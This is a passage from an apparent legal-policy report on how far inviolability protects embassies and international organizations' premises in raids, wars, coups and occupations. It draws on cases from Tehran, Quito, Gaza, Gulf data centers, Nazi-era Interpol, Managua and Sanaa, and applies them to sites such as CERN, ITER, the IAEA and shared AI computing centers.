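Many people in Britain were angry at this outcome, and Parliament passed the Diplomatic and Consular Premises Act in 1987. Under the Act, a building counts as diplomatic or consular premises only if the foreign secretary accepts it as such. The secretary can withdraw that acceptance, taking account of public safety and national security, but only if satisfied that international law permits it. This condition limits the Act considerably, because the 1961 treaty gives a host no clear right to cancel the status of an embassy that is still in use.

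Britain came close to testing this in 2012, when Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, took refuge in Ecuador's London embassy to avoid extradition to Sweden. British officials mentioned the 1987 Act in a message to Ecuador. Ecuador publicly denounced the message as a threat, and Britain never used the power. Police waited outside for years, until Ecuador withdrew Assange's asylum in April 2019 and its ambassador invited them in.

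### Washington, 2019

The rule in Article 22 depends on knowing who the head of the mission is. In January 2019 the United States recognized Juan Guaidó, the leader of Venezuela's parliament, as interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro, who still controlled the government and the army. It accepted Guaidó's envoy, Carlos Vecchio, as ambassador. Maduro's diplomats had to leave Washington, but American activists who opposed the change had moved into the embassy with the diplomats' permission and refused to go.

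On 16 May 2019 police entered and arrested the last four activists. The United States considered this lawful because the ambassador had consented and the people inside were trespassers. The activists believed that only Maduro's government could consent, because it actually ruled Venezuela. Many governments agreed that it did, and Maduro's delegates kept Venezuela's seat at the UN.

No international court decided the point. At the activists' trial in February 2020, the judge did not let them argue that Maduro was the lawful president, because American law leaves recognition to the US president. The jury could not agree on a verdict.

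The United States did not have to override the embassy's legal protection, because it had already chosen the person who could waive it. It also had little reason to fear retaliation, because it had withdrawn its own diplomats from Caracas in March.

### Quito, 2024

On 5 April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy and arrested Jorge Glas, a former vice president of Ecuador. Britain had declined to force its way into Ecuador's embassy. A court had convicted Glas of corruption in 2017. A judge released him five years later under an order that the courts then revoked, according to AFP's *México insiste en que Ecuador violó su embajada y el asilo diplomático* (2026). Glas had taken refuge in the Mexican embassy in December 2023, and Mexico had granted him asylum before the raid.

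Mexico cut diplomatic relations at once and sued Ecuador at the ICJ six days after the raid. Ecuador then filed its own case. It accused Mexico of "blatantly abusing" its mission to shelter a fugitive, Courthouse News reported, and asked the court to find that Mexico had breached a duty not to grant asylum to people being tried for, or convicted of, common crimes in ordinary courts (Confirmado's *México responderá ante CIJ señalamientos de Ecuador* (2024)).

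Ecuador may be right that Mexico should not have granted Glas asylum, since he had a criminal conviction and Latin American treaties limit asylum. But that would not justify the raid, because a host state may not enter an embassy without consent, even when the embassy misuses its premises. Ecuador's best legal outcome is probably a finding that both states broke the law.

Mexico also asked for emergency measures to protect its embassy and property. The judges refused in May 2024, finding "no urgency" because Ecuador had already promised to protect them (Corder, in *Top UN court declines to issue preliminary orders in Mexico-Ecuador dispute*). Both sides welcomed the decision. Ecuador's promises covered the building, its contents and its archives, and Glas stayed in prison.

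The case has moved slowly and was still open in early November 2026, 31 months after the raid (El Imparcial, *Batalla legal de México vs Ecuador ante la Corte Internacional*, 2026). In July 2024 the International Court of Justice (2024) gave Mexico until April 2025 to file its written argument and Ecuador until January 2026 to answer. Mexico had asked for a shorter timetable and Ecuador for more time to respond (El Sol de México, *México busca resolver “con la mayor rapidez” el conflicto con Ecuador*). Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, confirmed that this stage had ended on time and that the next was due in August 2026 (Sustaita, *Roberto Velasco explica por qué México y Ecuador no pueden retomar relaciones*, 2026).

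Glas was also still in prison that month. The Ecuadorian judge Enma Tapia had backed a ruling that his arrest was lawful, according to El Imparcial's *Jueza que avaló la entrada de policías a la embajada de México* (2026).

### What the breaches cost

Iran suffered the most serious consequences. It lost the use of its frozen assets for over a year and became isolated just before a long war. The United States broke off relations in April 1980 and had not restored them four decades later. Much of the harm was possible because Iran kept a great deal of money in American banks. If Iran had seized a weaker country's embassy, that country could have won the same judgment but done Iran little harm.

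Ecuador has suffered less for raiding Mexico's embassy. Mexico has no consular office in Ecuador, and the two governments communicate through Switzerland, according to La República's *México y Ecuador se enfrentan en el Mundial con sus relaciones diplomáticas* (2026). A week later, Velasco insisted that there was no channel of communication and could be none. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, wants Ecuador to acknowledge formally that it invaded the embassy before relations resume. The break has real consequences, particularly for Ecuadorians who live in Mexico or do business there. The Organization of American States condemned the raid by 29 votes to one, but Nicaragua was the only other country to break off relations with Ecuador.

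President Daniel Noboa, whom Mexico holds personally responsible for the raid, does not seem to have suffered at home, where voters re-elected him a year later. The ICJ may eventually order Ecuador to apologize or pay, but Noboa has already had the political benefits of the raid.

The United States faced almost no consequences for entering the Venezuelan embassy, partly because its argument about consent was defensible and partly because Maduro had few ways to retaliate. Britain, by contrast, suffered heavily for respecting the inviolability of an embassy in London.

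In these cases, the consequences for the host state depended mainly on what the injured state could do to it, and much less on how clear the violation was. The raid on the embassy in Quito was as clear a violation as the seizure of the one in Tehran, though far less cruel, since Iran held people for over a year.

The four cases are a small and unusual sample, since states run thousands of embassies and police almost never force their way in. Governments that decide against a raid seldom announce it, so the influence of reciprocity is mostly hidden. London is useful because it is one of the few well-known cases in which a government had a strong reason to enter and held back.

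### Organizations have members instead of embassies

If Austrian police entered the IAEA's headquarters, the agency could not expel an Austrian ambassador or search an Austrian building. Its members could expel Austria's ambassadors, but searching an Austrian embassy in reply would violate the 1961 treaty. Any member could also recall its own ambassador, restrict trade or stop paying for activities in Vienna, and about 180 members acting together would do far more damage than Mexico could do to Ecuador.

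The members may not act together, though. Each would bear the full consequences of its own quarrel with the host but share the benefit with all the others. Mexico broke off relations with Ecuador because the embassy was Mexican. Other governments in the region agreed that Ecuador had done wrong, but nearly all kept their ambassadors in Quito. The 139 governments that endorsed the ICJ's opinion on UNRWA behaved in much the same way toward Israel.

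A breach might draw a stronger response if the organization is small and has a few large contributors. If France, which takes part in ITER through the European Union, seized the reactor, all seven members would lose a very expensive investment and have reason to treat the seizure as an injury to themselves. But they could disagree about what to do. Russia and the European Union, for example, are unlikely to coordinate a response to France, and the EU would have to act against one of its own member states.

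Members can agree in advance how they will respond to a forced entry. A treaty could suspend the host's voting rights if this happens and release the other members from their payments to the host. A government would find it harder to stay out of the dispute if that meant breaking its own promise.

An organization's legal protection is backed by weaker sanctions than an embassy's, but it can last longer. A host can end an embassy's presence at any time by breaking off relations, as Britain did with Libya within a week. Switzerland, by contrast, has to give CERN two years' notice, and Austria has no right to expel the IAEA.

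### What the host would gain

Embassies rarely contain anything that the host could use for long. Ecuador wanted to arrest one man, and the Iranian militants wanted hostages to exchange for the Shah. A host that only wants troublesome foreigners out of the country can lawfully expel them, so it has no reason to storm the embassy.

Files are the main exception. The militants in Tehran pieced together shredded American documents and published them in dozens of volumes.

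Unlike an embassy, an international laboratory or computing site may hold equipment worth billions. Expelling the foreign staff would not satisfy a government that wanted the machines, and might be the first step toward taking them. The good record of embassies is therefore weak evidence about such a site, because hosts had little reason to want most of those buildings. Ecuador accepted a long break in relations with Mexico to put one politician in prison. A government could accept a much greater loss for a machine it thought vital to its security or economy.

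A host state would be more tempted to seize an AI cluster than CERN's collider or ITER's reactor. The collider would be of little use without the thousands of physicists who work with it, and the unfinished reactor would be a burden. Linked AI chips can run other people's programs, so a host with competent engineers could put them to its own use fairly quickly.

### Who could consent for an organization

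A host cannot recognize a new Director-General of the IAEA or CERN the way the United States recognized Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president. An organization's members appoint its head under its own rules, and the host has at most one vote among many. This makes the Washington method harder to use against an organization.

A host could still exploit a dispute over who represents a jointly owned facility or one of its members. If the members split over who should lead the facility and each faction elected its own director, the host could issue residence papers to the more cooperative one, accept that person's consent to entry and claim that it had respected inviolability. A similar problem could arise if a coup in a member state produced two delegations to the governing council and the host decided a close vote by giving visas to only one of them.

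The entry clauses in the CERN and IAEA agreements don't cover what happens if two people claim the post of Director-General. A host agreement could name the body that certifies the director and treat any entry as unauthorized while the post is in dispute. The IAEA's rule that a designated officer can also consent to entry is slightly riskier, because it gives the host more people to pressure.

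## Inviolable premises in armed conflict

The rules on embassies continue to apply in wartime. The 1961 treaty requires a host to protect an embassy after its diplomats have left, "even in case of armed conflict". The General Convention has no such provision, and lawyers disagree about how far inviolability protects an organization's buildings once fighting starts.

In a war, the host's enemy might attack the site, the host might requisition it for its war effort, or a foreign army might occupy the area and take control of the site. The organization's legal position differs in each case, because the states involved have made different promises. Switzerland promised CERN in 1955 not to enter or seize its site, but no other government is a party to that agreement. If a state outside CERN bombed Geneva, CERN would have to rely on the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian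 law, which binds all states at war.

### When an enemy may attack a building

The law of armed conflict allows armies to attack military objectives but not civilian objects. The main treaty on this distinction is Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977 to supplement the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, but its basic rules on targets are widely accepted as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

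Under Article 52, a building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Everything else is a civilian object. CERN's accelerator halls and the IAEA's laboratories are civilian objects because of their use, whoever owns them. If the Swiss army put an air-defense radar on a CERN roof, an enemy could treat that building as a military objective until the radar was gone.

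The rule of proportionality in Article 51 also forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand. Hitting the radar at night with a small guided missile might be lawful even if the missile wrecked an expensive detector in the hall below. Leveling the hall with 200 physicists inside probably would not be lawful if the army could replace the radar within a day. Article 57 requires the attacker to check the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm to civilians, and warn them unless circumstances do not permit it.

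Article 56 gives stronger protection to dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations". States may not attack them, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A power station loses this protection only if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

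Article 56 covers a closed list of installations, which does not include laboratories or data centers. ITER is a nuclear installation under French law, but it falls outside the list because it is an experiment that will not generate electricity. The IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf handle nuclear samples but do not generate electricity either. An attacker would still have to count a possible release of radiation from these sites as civilian harm under the proportionality rule. A data center next to a nuclear power station might benefit indirectly, since Article 56 also forbids attacks on nearby military objectives that could cause a release from the station.

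### Damage to UN buildings in Gaza

The dispute over whether inviolability protects UN buildings beyond these rules has mostly been about Gaza. After Israel's offensive there in the winter of 2008–2009, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed a board to investigate nine incidents. According to the United Nations' *Letter dated 4 May 2009 from the Secretary-General* (2009), the board held Israel responsible for seven incidents and a Palestinian faction, most likely Hamas, for one. It could not reach a conclusion on the ninth.

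The worst damage was at UNRWA's headquarters compound in Gaza City on 15 January 2009, when 600 to 700 civilians were sheltering there. Israeli artillery hit the compound, which held about 170,000 liters of diesel, with three high-explosive shells and at least eight casings from white phosphorus smoke shells. UN staff repeatedly asked their Israeli contacts to stop, but the shelling continued for more than two hours despite assurances. The fires destroyed entire warehouses of food and medicine. Israeli officials claimed that Palestinians had fired from the compound, but the board found no evidence of this and called the shelling reckless.

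The law of armed conflict already forbids reckless shelling of a civilian site, so the board's view of inviolability mattered more at the UNRWA health center in Bureij. Israel dropped a precision bomb on an apartment building about 20 meters from the center, and the blast injured nine employees and three patients, one of whom died. The board could not tell whether Hamas was using the apartment building. If it was, the harm to the health center might have been lawful incidental damage under that law. The board found a breach of inviolability anyway, because "demands of military expediency" could not override the rule. On this view, an army can breach the inviolability of a UN building without aiming at it or hitting it directly.

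In his covering letter, Ban pointed out that a board of inquiry is not a court and makes no legal findings. Israel rejected the report as "tendentious, patently biased", according to Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Board of Inquiry Report on Operation Cast Lead*.

The board put the UN's losses in the seven incidents at more than $11.1 million, most of them UNRWA's. Israel paid $10.5 million, and the UN agreed that this settled the financial side of the matter (UN News' *Israel compensates UN for damages during last year’s Gaza offensive* (2010)). An Israeli diplomat described the payment as ex gratia, meaning that Israel accepted no liability (Arab News' *Israel pays UN $10.5m for damage* (2010)). The UN therefore cannot cite the payment as proof that Israel accepted the UN's view of the law.

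### Whether inviolability adds anything

De Serpa Soares (2024), then the UN's Legal Counsel, defended the UN's position in a speech to diplomats. He argued that the General Convention has no exception for war, unlike the main treaty on civil and political rights, which lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency. He also cited the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which concluded in 2011 that treaties founding international organizations are of a kind that continues during armed conflict.

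De Serpa Soares's opponents rely on the principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one, and they treat the law of armed conflict as the specific rule in a war. He reasoned that the General Convention is more specific, because it covers only UN property while the law of armed conflict covers all civilian objects. He added that under Article 103 of the UN Charter, obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties. On this reasoning, an attack that damages a UN building would breach the Charter even if it complied with the law of armed conflict, unless the attacker had one of the general excuses that international law allows.

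UN practice has been less consistent than this suggests. A second board examined damage to UNRWA sites in the 2014 Gaza war and, as de Serpa Soares acknowledged, described none of the incidents as a breach of inviolability. The Secretary-General restated the principle in his covering letter.

Pomson takes the opposite view in the Lieber Institute's *Damage to UN Premises in Armed Conflict*. The law of armed conflict has no special rules for UN premises, so he applies the general ones. He notes that the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, makes attacking a UN aid or peacekeeping facility a war crime only if the facility still has the protection of a civilian object. This provision is good evidence of when a soldier commits a crime, but it does not settle whether a government has broken a separate promise to the UN.

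Other critics object that absolute inviolability is unworkable. Shany and Cohen (2025), in *Evaluating the ICJ’s UNRWA Advisory Opinion*, describe UNRWA as in practice the civilian government of Gaza, with hundreds of sites that hundreds of thousands of people use every day. Israel says that Hamas deliberately placed military targets in, beside and under many of them. Shany and Cohen argue that if all incidental damage violated the Charter, armed groups would have a reason to fight from UN buildings. They also doubt that a realistic version of the rule would add anything to the protection that schools and hospitals already have.

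Shraga (2015), in *UN Premises as “Cities of Refuge”*, finds that the law of armed conflict does not adequately protect UN buildings and that their inviolability is irrelevant. She proposes giving them special protection, like that of hospitals, through an agreement whose parties would include Israel and the UN.

*The inviolability of the United Nations in armed conflicts* (Mageste Castelar Campos, 2026) gives the most persuasive account, treating inviolability and the law of armed conflict as applying at the same time. Inviolability protects an organization's independence, while the law of armed conflict protects civilians, so an attack can violate one or both. If fighters shoot from an UNRWA school, the school may become a military objective, but attacking them there could still breach the General Convention.

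On this reading, a commander who followed the targeting rules at Bureij would not be a war criminal, but Israel could still owe the UN compensation for the damage. That also answers much of Shany and Cohen's objection, because a duty to pay afterward does not stop an army from defending itself, though it also does little to protect the people inside the building.

### What the Court decided in 2025

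The ICJ took up the question in its opinion on UNRWA, when the damage was far greater than in 2009. The text published by the United Nations gives UNRWA's own figures for 7 October 2023 to early September 2025. The agency counted 907 incidents that affected its premises and the people in them, and the fighting had affected 312 of its installations. At least 845 people had died while sheltering in its buildings, and 2,554 had been injured. The Court did not determine who caused each incident or whether it was lawful.

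The Court advised that the UN's immunities under the Charter and the General Convention remain in force during a war (para. 186). The same applies to the inviolability of UN premises and the ban on interfering with UN property, and all parties to the fighting must respect both (para. 196). The Court recognized that the UN might lose control of a building during a war. The UN itself decides whether the building is still its premises, and its decision carries the same strong presumption as the Secretary-General's findings on staff immunity.

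The judges were less definite about damage. They wrote that destruction from military activities "may amount to a violation" of the General Convention. This could mean that damage allowed by the law of armed conflict is not a violation. Mageste Castelar Campos thinks that "may" more likely leaves room for excuses within the law on inviolability, such as the UN's consent. He observes that this part of the opinion does not mention proportionality, which the judges would probably have discussed if they had meant to apply the targeting rules. But they could also have written that military necessity is no defense, as the board did in 2009, and they did not. The opinion therefore rules out the theory that the Convention lapses in wartime, but it does not clearly decide what the Convention requires of an army attacking a lawful target nearby.

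Li, a research assistant in international law, criticizes this vagueness in Völkerrechtsblog's *The UN in the Line of Fire* (2026). He cites 18 submissions to the Court that rejected limits based on military necessity or similar grounds, and claims that no state took the opposite view. This overstates the agreement. *Third State Submissions* (Panchal, Midani and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 participants in the case and reports that Israel argued states may withhold UN immunities over legitimate security concerns, while Hungary argued that UNRWA's alleged lack of neutrality could justify limits. Luxembourg and the League of Arab States argued that inviolability or immunity was absolute. But Israel and Hungary were mainly defending the ban on UNRWA, so the summaries of their arguments provide little information about incidental damage from bombing.

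Li also proposes a UN office that could decide quickly whether to lift the protection, because an army is unlikely to ask the UN's permission before it fires at a building that fighters have taken over.

#### Organizations outside the UN

CERN, ITER and the IAEA would have difficulty using these arguments. Article 103 of the Charter helps only the UN, because the three organizations' immunities come from other treaties. The International Law Commission also left treaties between states and organizations out of its 2011 articles, so the articles don't cover Switzerland's agreement with CERN or Austria's with the IAEA.

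The ICJ based paragraph 186 partly on the UN's work in areas of conflict. Mageste Castelar Campos asks whether the same reasoning would cover the WHO or the UN's food agency, whose main work is not keeping the peace. It would fit the IAEA fairly well, since its inspections are meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but it would fit a physics laboratory poorly. CERN's lawyers would do better to cite paragraph 196, where the Court reasoned that an organization must be able to work independently "under all circumstances". They could use it against Switzerland or France, but not against an attacker that had made no commitments to CERN.

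### Strikes on data centers in the Gulf

An enemy now has more reason to attack a computing site than an ordinary laboratory. At the start of March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services data centers. The company said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression did further harm. According to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026), the outages affected banks.

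*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented deliberate targeting of commercial data centers in a military operation. In later attacks, according to SMEX, Iran damaged Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in March and April, and American and Israeli forces reportedly hit at least two data centers in Tehran, one with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

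The Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the Gulf strikes and said that the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". If that was true, the sites could have been military objectives under Article 52. The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether they had any military use. Researchers at Just Security, quoted by Georgia Tech, noted that the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on its military bases. Moving such data to the Gulf would have needed special authorization, and the researchers knew of none. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the Iranian strikes likely war crimes.

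The Guard's claim was weak on this evidence, but a data center that runs an army's software can become a military objective. If the same machines also serve hospitals and shops, the attacker would have to weigh the civilian harm. The proportionality rule lists deaths, injuries and damage to objects, so a government lawyer could argue that the loss of a bank's service does not count.

Outsiders also cannot see whose programs a server is running. An enemy may act on suspicion, as Iran seems to have done, and the owner cannot easily disprove that suspicion without revealing its customers' data. Iran also labeled facilities of Microsoft, Google and other companies "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", according to The Intercept. An international organization's computers would face the same suspicion if one of its member states were at war. Its best protection would be a strict ban on military work,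 with inspections that the other side had some reason to trust.

### Requisition by a host at war

Governments at war commandeer factories, vehicles and buildings, usually under emergency laws that promise compensation. The General Convention and the treaties of CERN, the IAEA and ITER ban requisition, with no exception for war. The ICJ's 2025 opinion applies the General Convention's ban in wartime, so a UN member could not defend seizing a UN warehouse by citing its own emergency laws.

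The security clauses in CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France make it less secure than the others. Any host could also plead necessity, but the plea would fail if, for example, its army wanted to repair trucks in CERN's workshops, because the army could use other workshops. The plea would be more credible if the organization owned something the host could not get elsewhere in time, such as a very large computing center.

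A host that took over a site for its army would also expose it to attack. If soldiers repaired trucks in CERN's workshops, the workshops would be contributing to military action, and the enemy could lawfully bomb them if the strike was proportionate. CERN's protests would not change that, because the targeting rules depend on how the building is used, not on who consented. The host could do much the same damage without requisitioning the site, by rationing electricity or calling up the contractors' employees.

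### Neutral hosts

Switzerland and Austria are neutral, which should make all of these dangers less likely. Under the fifth Hague Convention of 1907, warring states may not move troops or supplies across neutral territory, and the neutral state must not let them. ITER's host, France, belongs to NATO and could be drawn into a war by an attack on an ally. CERN's hosts are France and Switzerland, so an enemy of France that respected Swiss neutrality could still attack French power lines and stop CERN's accelerators on both sides of the border.

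Neutrality protects a state only if the states at war respect it. Germany invaded Belgium and the Netherlands in 1940 although both were neutral. It never invaded Switzerland, but the International Labour Organization still moved its working center from Geneva to Montreal that year, because Switzerland was nearly surrounded and staff feared that the organization would be cut off.

The law of neutrality also predates remote computing. The 1907 convention does not oblige a neutral state to stop warring governments from using its telegraph and telephone cables, as long as it treats both sides alike. A neutral host could argue that renting out computing power is similar, but an enemy could answer that a data center used to help choose targets does far more than carry messages.

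### Control by an occupier

An occupier gains control of the site without becoming its lawful host. The ICJ reasoned that Israel must respect the UN's immunities in occupied territory because Israel is itself a UN member and has accepted the General Convention. An occupier of Geneva that had not joined any treaty on CERN's immunities would owe CERN no such duty.

CERN would then depend on the Hague Regulations, the 1907 rules on land warfare, which bind all states as customary law. Article 43 requires an occupier to respect the laws in force unless "absolutely prevented". Treaties are part of domestic law in Switzerland, so CERN could argue that its 1955 agreement was one of those laws. Article 56 fits CERN very well, because it treats the property of institutions devoted to science as private property and forbids its seizure, even if a state owns it.

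A computing center would have a weaker case. Article 53 lets an occupier seize equipment for transmitting news, even from private owners, but requires it to return the equipment and pay compensation when peace is made. The drafters had telegraphs in mind, but an occupying army could apply the article to servers and network cables. Any machines returned after the war would probably be obsolete.

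## When the host regime seized power or ignores its treaties

A government that takes power in a coup inherits all the host state's commitments to an international organization, whereas an occupying army may have made none. But coup governments have usually just broken their country's constitution, so there is reason to doubt that they will respect a treaty they did not sign.

### Why treaties survive a coup

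The classic authority is the Tinoco arbitration, which the United Nations reports as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923). In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the army to overthrow the president. He called an election, won it by about 61,000 votes to 259, replaced the constitution and ruled until August 1919. In August 1920 the restored constitutional government passed a law canceling his contracts. The law hurt a British-owned oil company with a concession from Tinoco and a bank that held 998,000 colones in his banknotes, so Britain took up their claims.

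Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's regime had never been a proper government, because it violated the constitution of 1871 and because the United States, Britain, France and Italy had refused to recognize it. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, rejected both points. He reasoned that no revolution could ever produce a government if the new government had to conform to the old constitution. Tinoco's regime counted as a government because it controlled the country. The courts sat, the legislature passed laws and nobody else in the country claimed to govern. The refusals to recognize him were weak evidence against this, since those governments objected to how he had come to power and did not doubt that he held it. Tinoco's acts could therefore bind his successors, although Taft rejected both British claims on their particular facts.

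A coup leader who inherits a headquarters agreement is in the reverse position, because a lawful government made the agreement and he is the usurper. Taft relied on a principle that covers both cases, quoting the American jurist John Bassett Moore: "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". The treaty on embassies bound Iran's revolutionary government in 1979, although the Shah's government had joined it. If a junta seized power in Austria, the IAEA agreement would bind it immediately, whether or not other governments recognized the junta.

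The principle works less well when two governments claim the same country. Taft asked whether any "opposing force" claimed to be the government in Tinoco's place, and in a civil war one does. Under the general law of state responsibility, what rebels do counts as the state's conduct only if they become its government. An organization in rebel territory may therefore have a treaty only with a government that cannot help it.

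### Countermeasures

A regime may accept that a treaty binds it but claim that the organization broke the law first. International law lets an injured state take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer comply. They must be proportionate and temporary, and their effects should be reversible as far as possible.

Article 50 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires a state taking countermeasures to respect the inviolability of diplomatic and consular agents, premises, archives and documents. The article does not mention international organizations, so a host state might conclude that its police could enter the IAEA's headquarters as a countermeasure, even though they could not enter an embassy.

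That conclusion is probably wrong. The 2001 articles don't cover wrongs committed by organizations, which the International Law Commission addressed in a second set ten years later. Article 53 of that set (Centre for International Law, *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations*, 2011) requires a state taking countermeasures against an organization to respect whatever inviolability the organization's agents, premises and archives have. Article 52 bars a member state from taking countermeasures that conflict with the organization's rules. Both sets also preserve any agreed procedure for settling disputes, so Austria would still have to go to arbitration with the IAEA.

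But the later articles carry less authority. Neither set is a treaty, but courts have cited the 2001 articles for years as a statement of existing law. The International Law Commission (2011) acknowledged in its commentary on the later set that it had little practice involving organizations to draw on. A regime's lawyers could therefore argue that Article 53 is a proposal rather than existing law, so the organization would do better to rely first on its own headquarters agreement.

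A state injured by the host's breach can also take countermeasures. These don't have to be the same kind of act as the breach, because the injured state may be unable to take the same measure, as the International Law Commission explained in its commentary on the 2001 articles on state responsibility. If a member of the organization counted as injured, it could freeze the host's bank deposits after a raid. The articles leave open whether a state that the breach affects only indirectly may do the same.

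### The police commission in Vienna

Germany took control of the International Criminal Police Commission, which later became Interpol, without breaching any inviolability, because no treaty protected it. The Commission began in Vienna in 1923 as a network of national police forces and rested on cooperation between them.

Deflem (2002), in *The Logic of Nazification*, describes how the Nazis gained control of the commission through its own rules. In 1934 its members accepted an Italian proposal to make the head of the Vienna police its president, and in 1937 they agreed to keep this arrangement until 1942. German troops entered Austria on 12 March 1938. That day the commission's president, Michael Skubl, learned that Heinrich Himmler, chief of the German police, was demanding his resignation. The new authorities imprisoned Skubl until 1945. Otto Steinhäusl, whom the Nazis had approved as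 the new head of the Vienna police, became president of the commission in April.

Steinhäusl died in June 1940. Oskar Dressler, who had kept his job as the commission's secretary general since 1923, then joined Nazi officials in proposing Reinhard Heydrich, chief of the German Security Police, as Steinhäusl's successor. Police officials from 15 of the more than 40 member states agreed. The organizers reached the two-thirds they needed by leaving out countries they could not contact and treating abstentions as consent. Heydrich announced that the vote had been unanimous and that the headquarters would move to Berlin, where the commission became part of the German criminal police.

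Deflem thinks the regime at first wanted influence and a respectable image abroad, and later control. It kept up the appearance of normal business throughout the war. A German memorandum from May 1944 suggested that keeping many countries in the commission could help Germany obtain better peace terms.

Deflem doubts that the commission was much practical use to the Nazis. It held fewer than 4,000 case files before the war and 18,000 at the end, far fewer than Germany could get from the police of the countries it occupied. Even a small card index, however, can do great harm to a small, persecuted group. *The Evolution of International Policing against Gypsies in Central Europe* treats the commission as more important. It traces a framework for controlling Roma across borders to the commission's work in 1931 and finds that Nazi control redirected that work after 1938.

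Germany faced few consequences for the takeover. The FBI joined the commission in June 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, and FBI director J. Edgar Hoover at first assured the State Department that the commission was an "independent entity". He ended contact only in December 1941, after the commission's letters began to arrive from a Berlin address. The war had already cut off several other members.

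American troops found some of the files, covering 18,000 criminals, in Berlin in August 1945, and the commission's first postwar president, the Belgian Florent Louwage, had about 4,000 files in Brussels by 1946. Accounts of what happened to the rest conflict. In 1956 the members adopted a new constitution and the name Interpol, and the organization became autonomous by collecting dues from them, according to INTERPOL's *How our history started*.

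A ban on entering the premises would not have saved the commission, because the host's police chief lawfully headed it. Members can prevent this by ensuring that no host-state official automatically gets a post in the organization.

### The OAS office in Managua

Nicaragua's seizure of an Organization of American States (OAS) office in 2022 was far cruder. Daniel Ortega had returned to power in 2007, and the authorities arrested seven presidential candidates before the November 2021 election. The OAS, the regional body based in Washington, declared the election illegitimate. Nicaragua then gave notice that it was leaving the organization, which takes two years under the OAS Charter.

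Nicaragua's foreign minister announced on 24 April 2022 that the government was closing the OAS office in Managua, three days after the OAS suspended Russia, a Nicaraguan ally, as an observer. Police occupied the office minutes later and seized its files, according to Confidencial's *OAS demands restitution of its expropriated offices in Nicaragua*.

The Charter still bound Nicaragua, and Verfassungsblog's *Nicaragua's OAS Raid and the Inter-American System* (2022) calls the raid a clear breach of Article 133, which gives the OAS the immunities it needs for its work. Nicaragua had told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in 2020 that a state's obligations do not change during the notice period. In its advisory opinion that year, the court went further and held that a withdrawal needs a "minimum level of democratic quality". On that view, rulers who have dismantled a democracy cannot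 validly take their country out of the treaty. The idea is attractive, but it does not help an organization get police out of its building.

At the OAS, the ambassador of Antigua and Barbuda condemned the raid as a violation of the 1961 treaty on embassies, which does not cover the offices of organizations. His mistake was understandable, because the OAS Charter promises only necessary immunities and does not explicitly ban entry.

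The government expropriated the building to create a "Museum of Infamy". The OAS rented its office there from two sisters, so the government took the building from them rather than from the organization. The office measured only 296 square meters, and the government can hardly have wanted the property for its value. The seizure was mainly a gesture of defiance, though the police may also have wanted the files.

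On 28 April OAS staff recovered some of the organization's belongings, loading equipment, furniture and documents into trucks while dozens of police officers watched, the Spanish news agency EFE reported. It is unclear whether the police had kept or copied any of the papers. On 13 May, 29 of the 34 delegations voted for a resolution demanding the return of the premises, and none voted against. In August the government gave the building to a state university, whose rector described the old office as a colonial ministry in the service of the United States, according to EFE.

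Nicaragua faced few consequences for the seizure. An opposition alliance asked for a meeting of foreign ministers, noting that the OAS had held one in 2012 when Britain only threatened Ecuador's embassy in London. Governments condemned the seizure, but the regime still gets money from international bodies. On 3 December 2026 Nicaragua's parliament approved a $170 million loan from the Central American Bank for Economic Integration for water and sewers in four towns (Martínez, 2026, *Asamblea aprueba préstamo de 170 millones de dólares para mejorar el servicio*). The bank's member governments include Costa Rica, which had voted for the OAS resolution.

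### UN staff and offices in Sanaa

The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement, seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014. They govern much of the north, while most states recognize a rival, Saudi-backed government. Yemen joined the General Convention long before the war, but the Houthis are not clearly its government under Taft's test, because their rival also claims the country and is fighting them for it. The UN calls them the "de facto authorities" and has to deal with them because the recognized government has no power in Sanaa.

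In June 2024 the Houthis detained 13 UN staff in a wave of raids. More raids followed in 2025. At the end of August, after an Israeli strike killed their prime minister, the Houthis entered UN offices in Sanaa and detained at least 11 more people. By December 2025 they held 69 UN staff. They held 73 in June 2026, according to Khabar Agency's *UN Reports 73 Staff Detained by Houthis, Demands Immediate Release* (2026), and around 70 in late November, according to Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026).

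The small fall is not a sign that the Houthis are relenting. One of the detainees, Mohammed al-Shami of the UN's human rights office, died in custody in 2026, and his family learned of it only about a month later. He was the second UN employee to die in Houthi detention. The UN requested an independent investigation and access to the others, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026). Since 18 August 2026 the Houthis have also referred at least eight people who worked in human rights or humanitarian aid for prosecution on spying charges that carry the death penalty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026).

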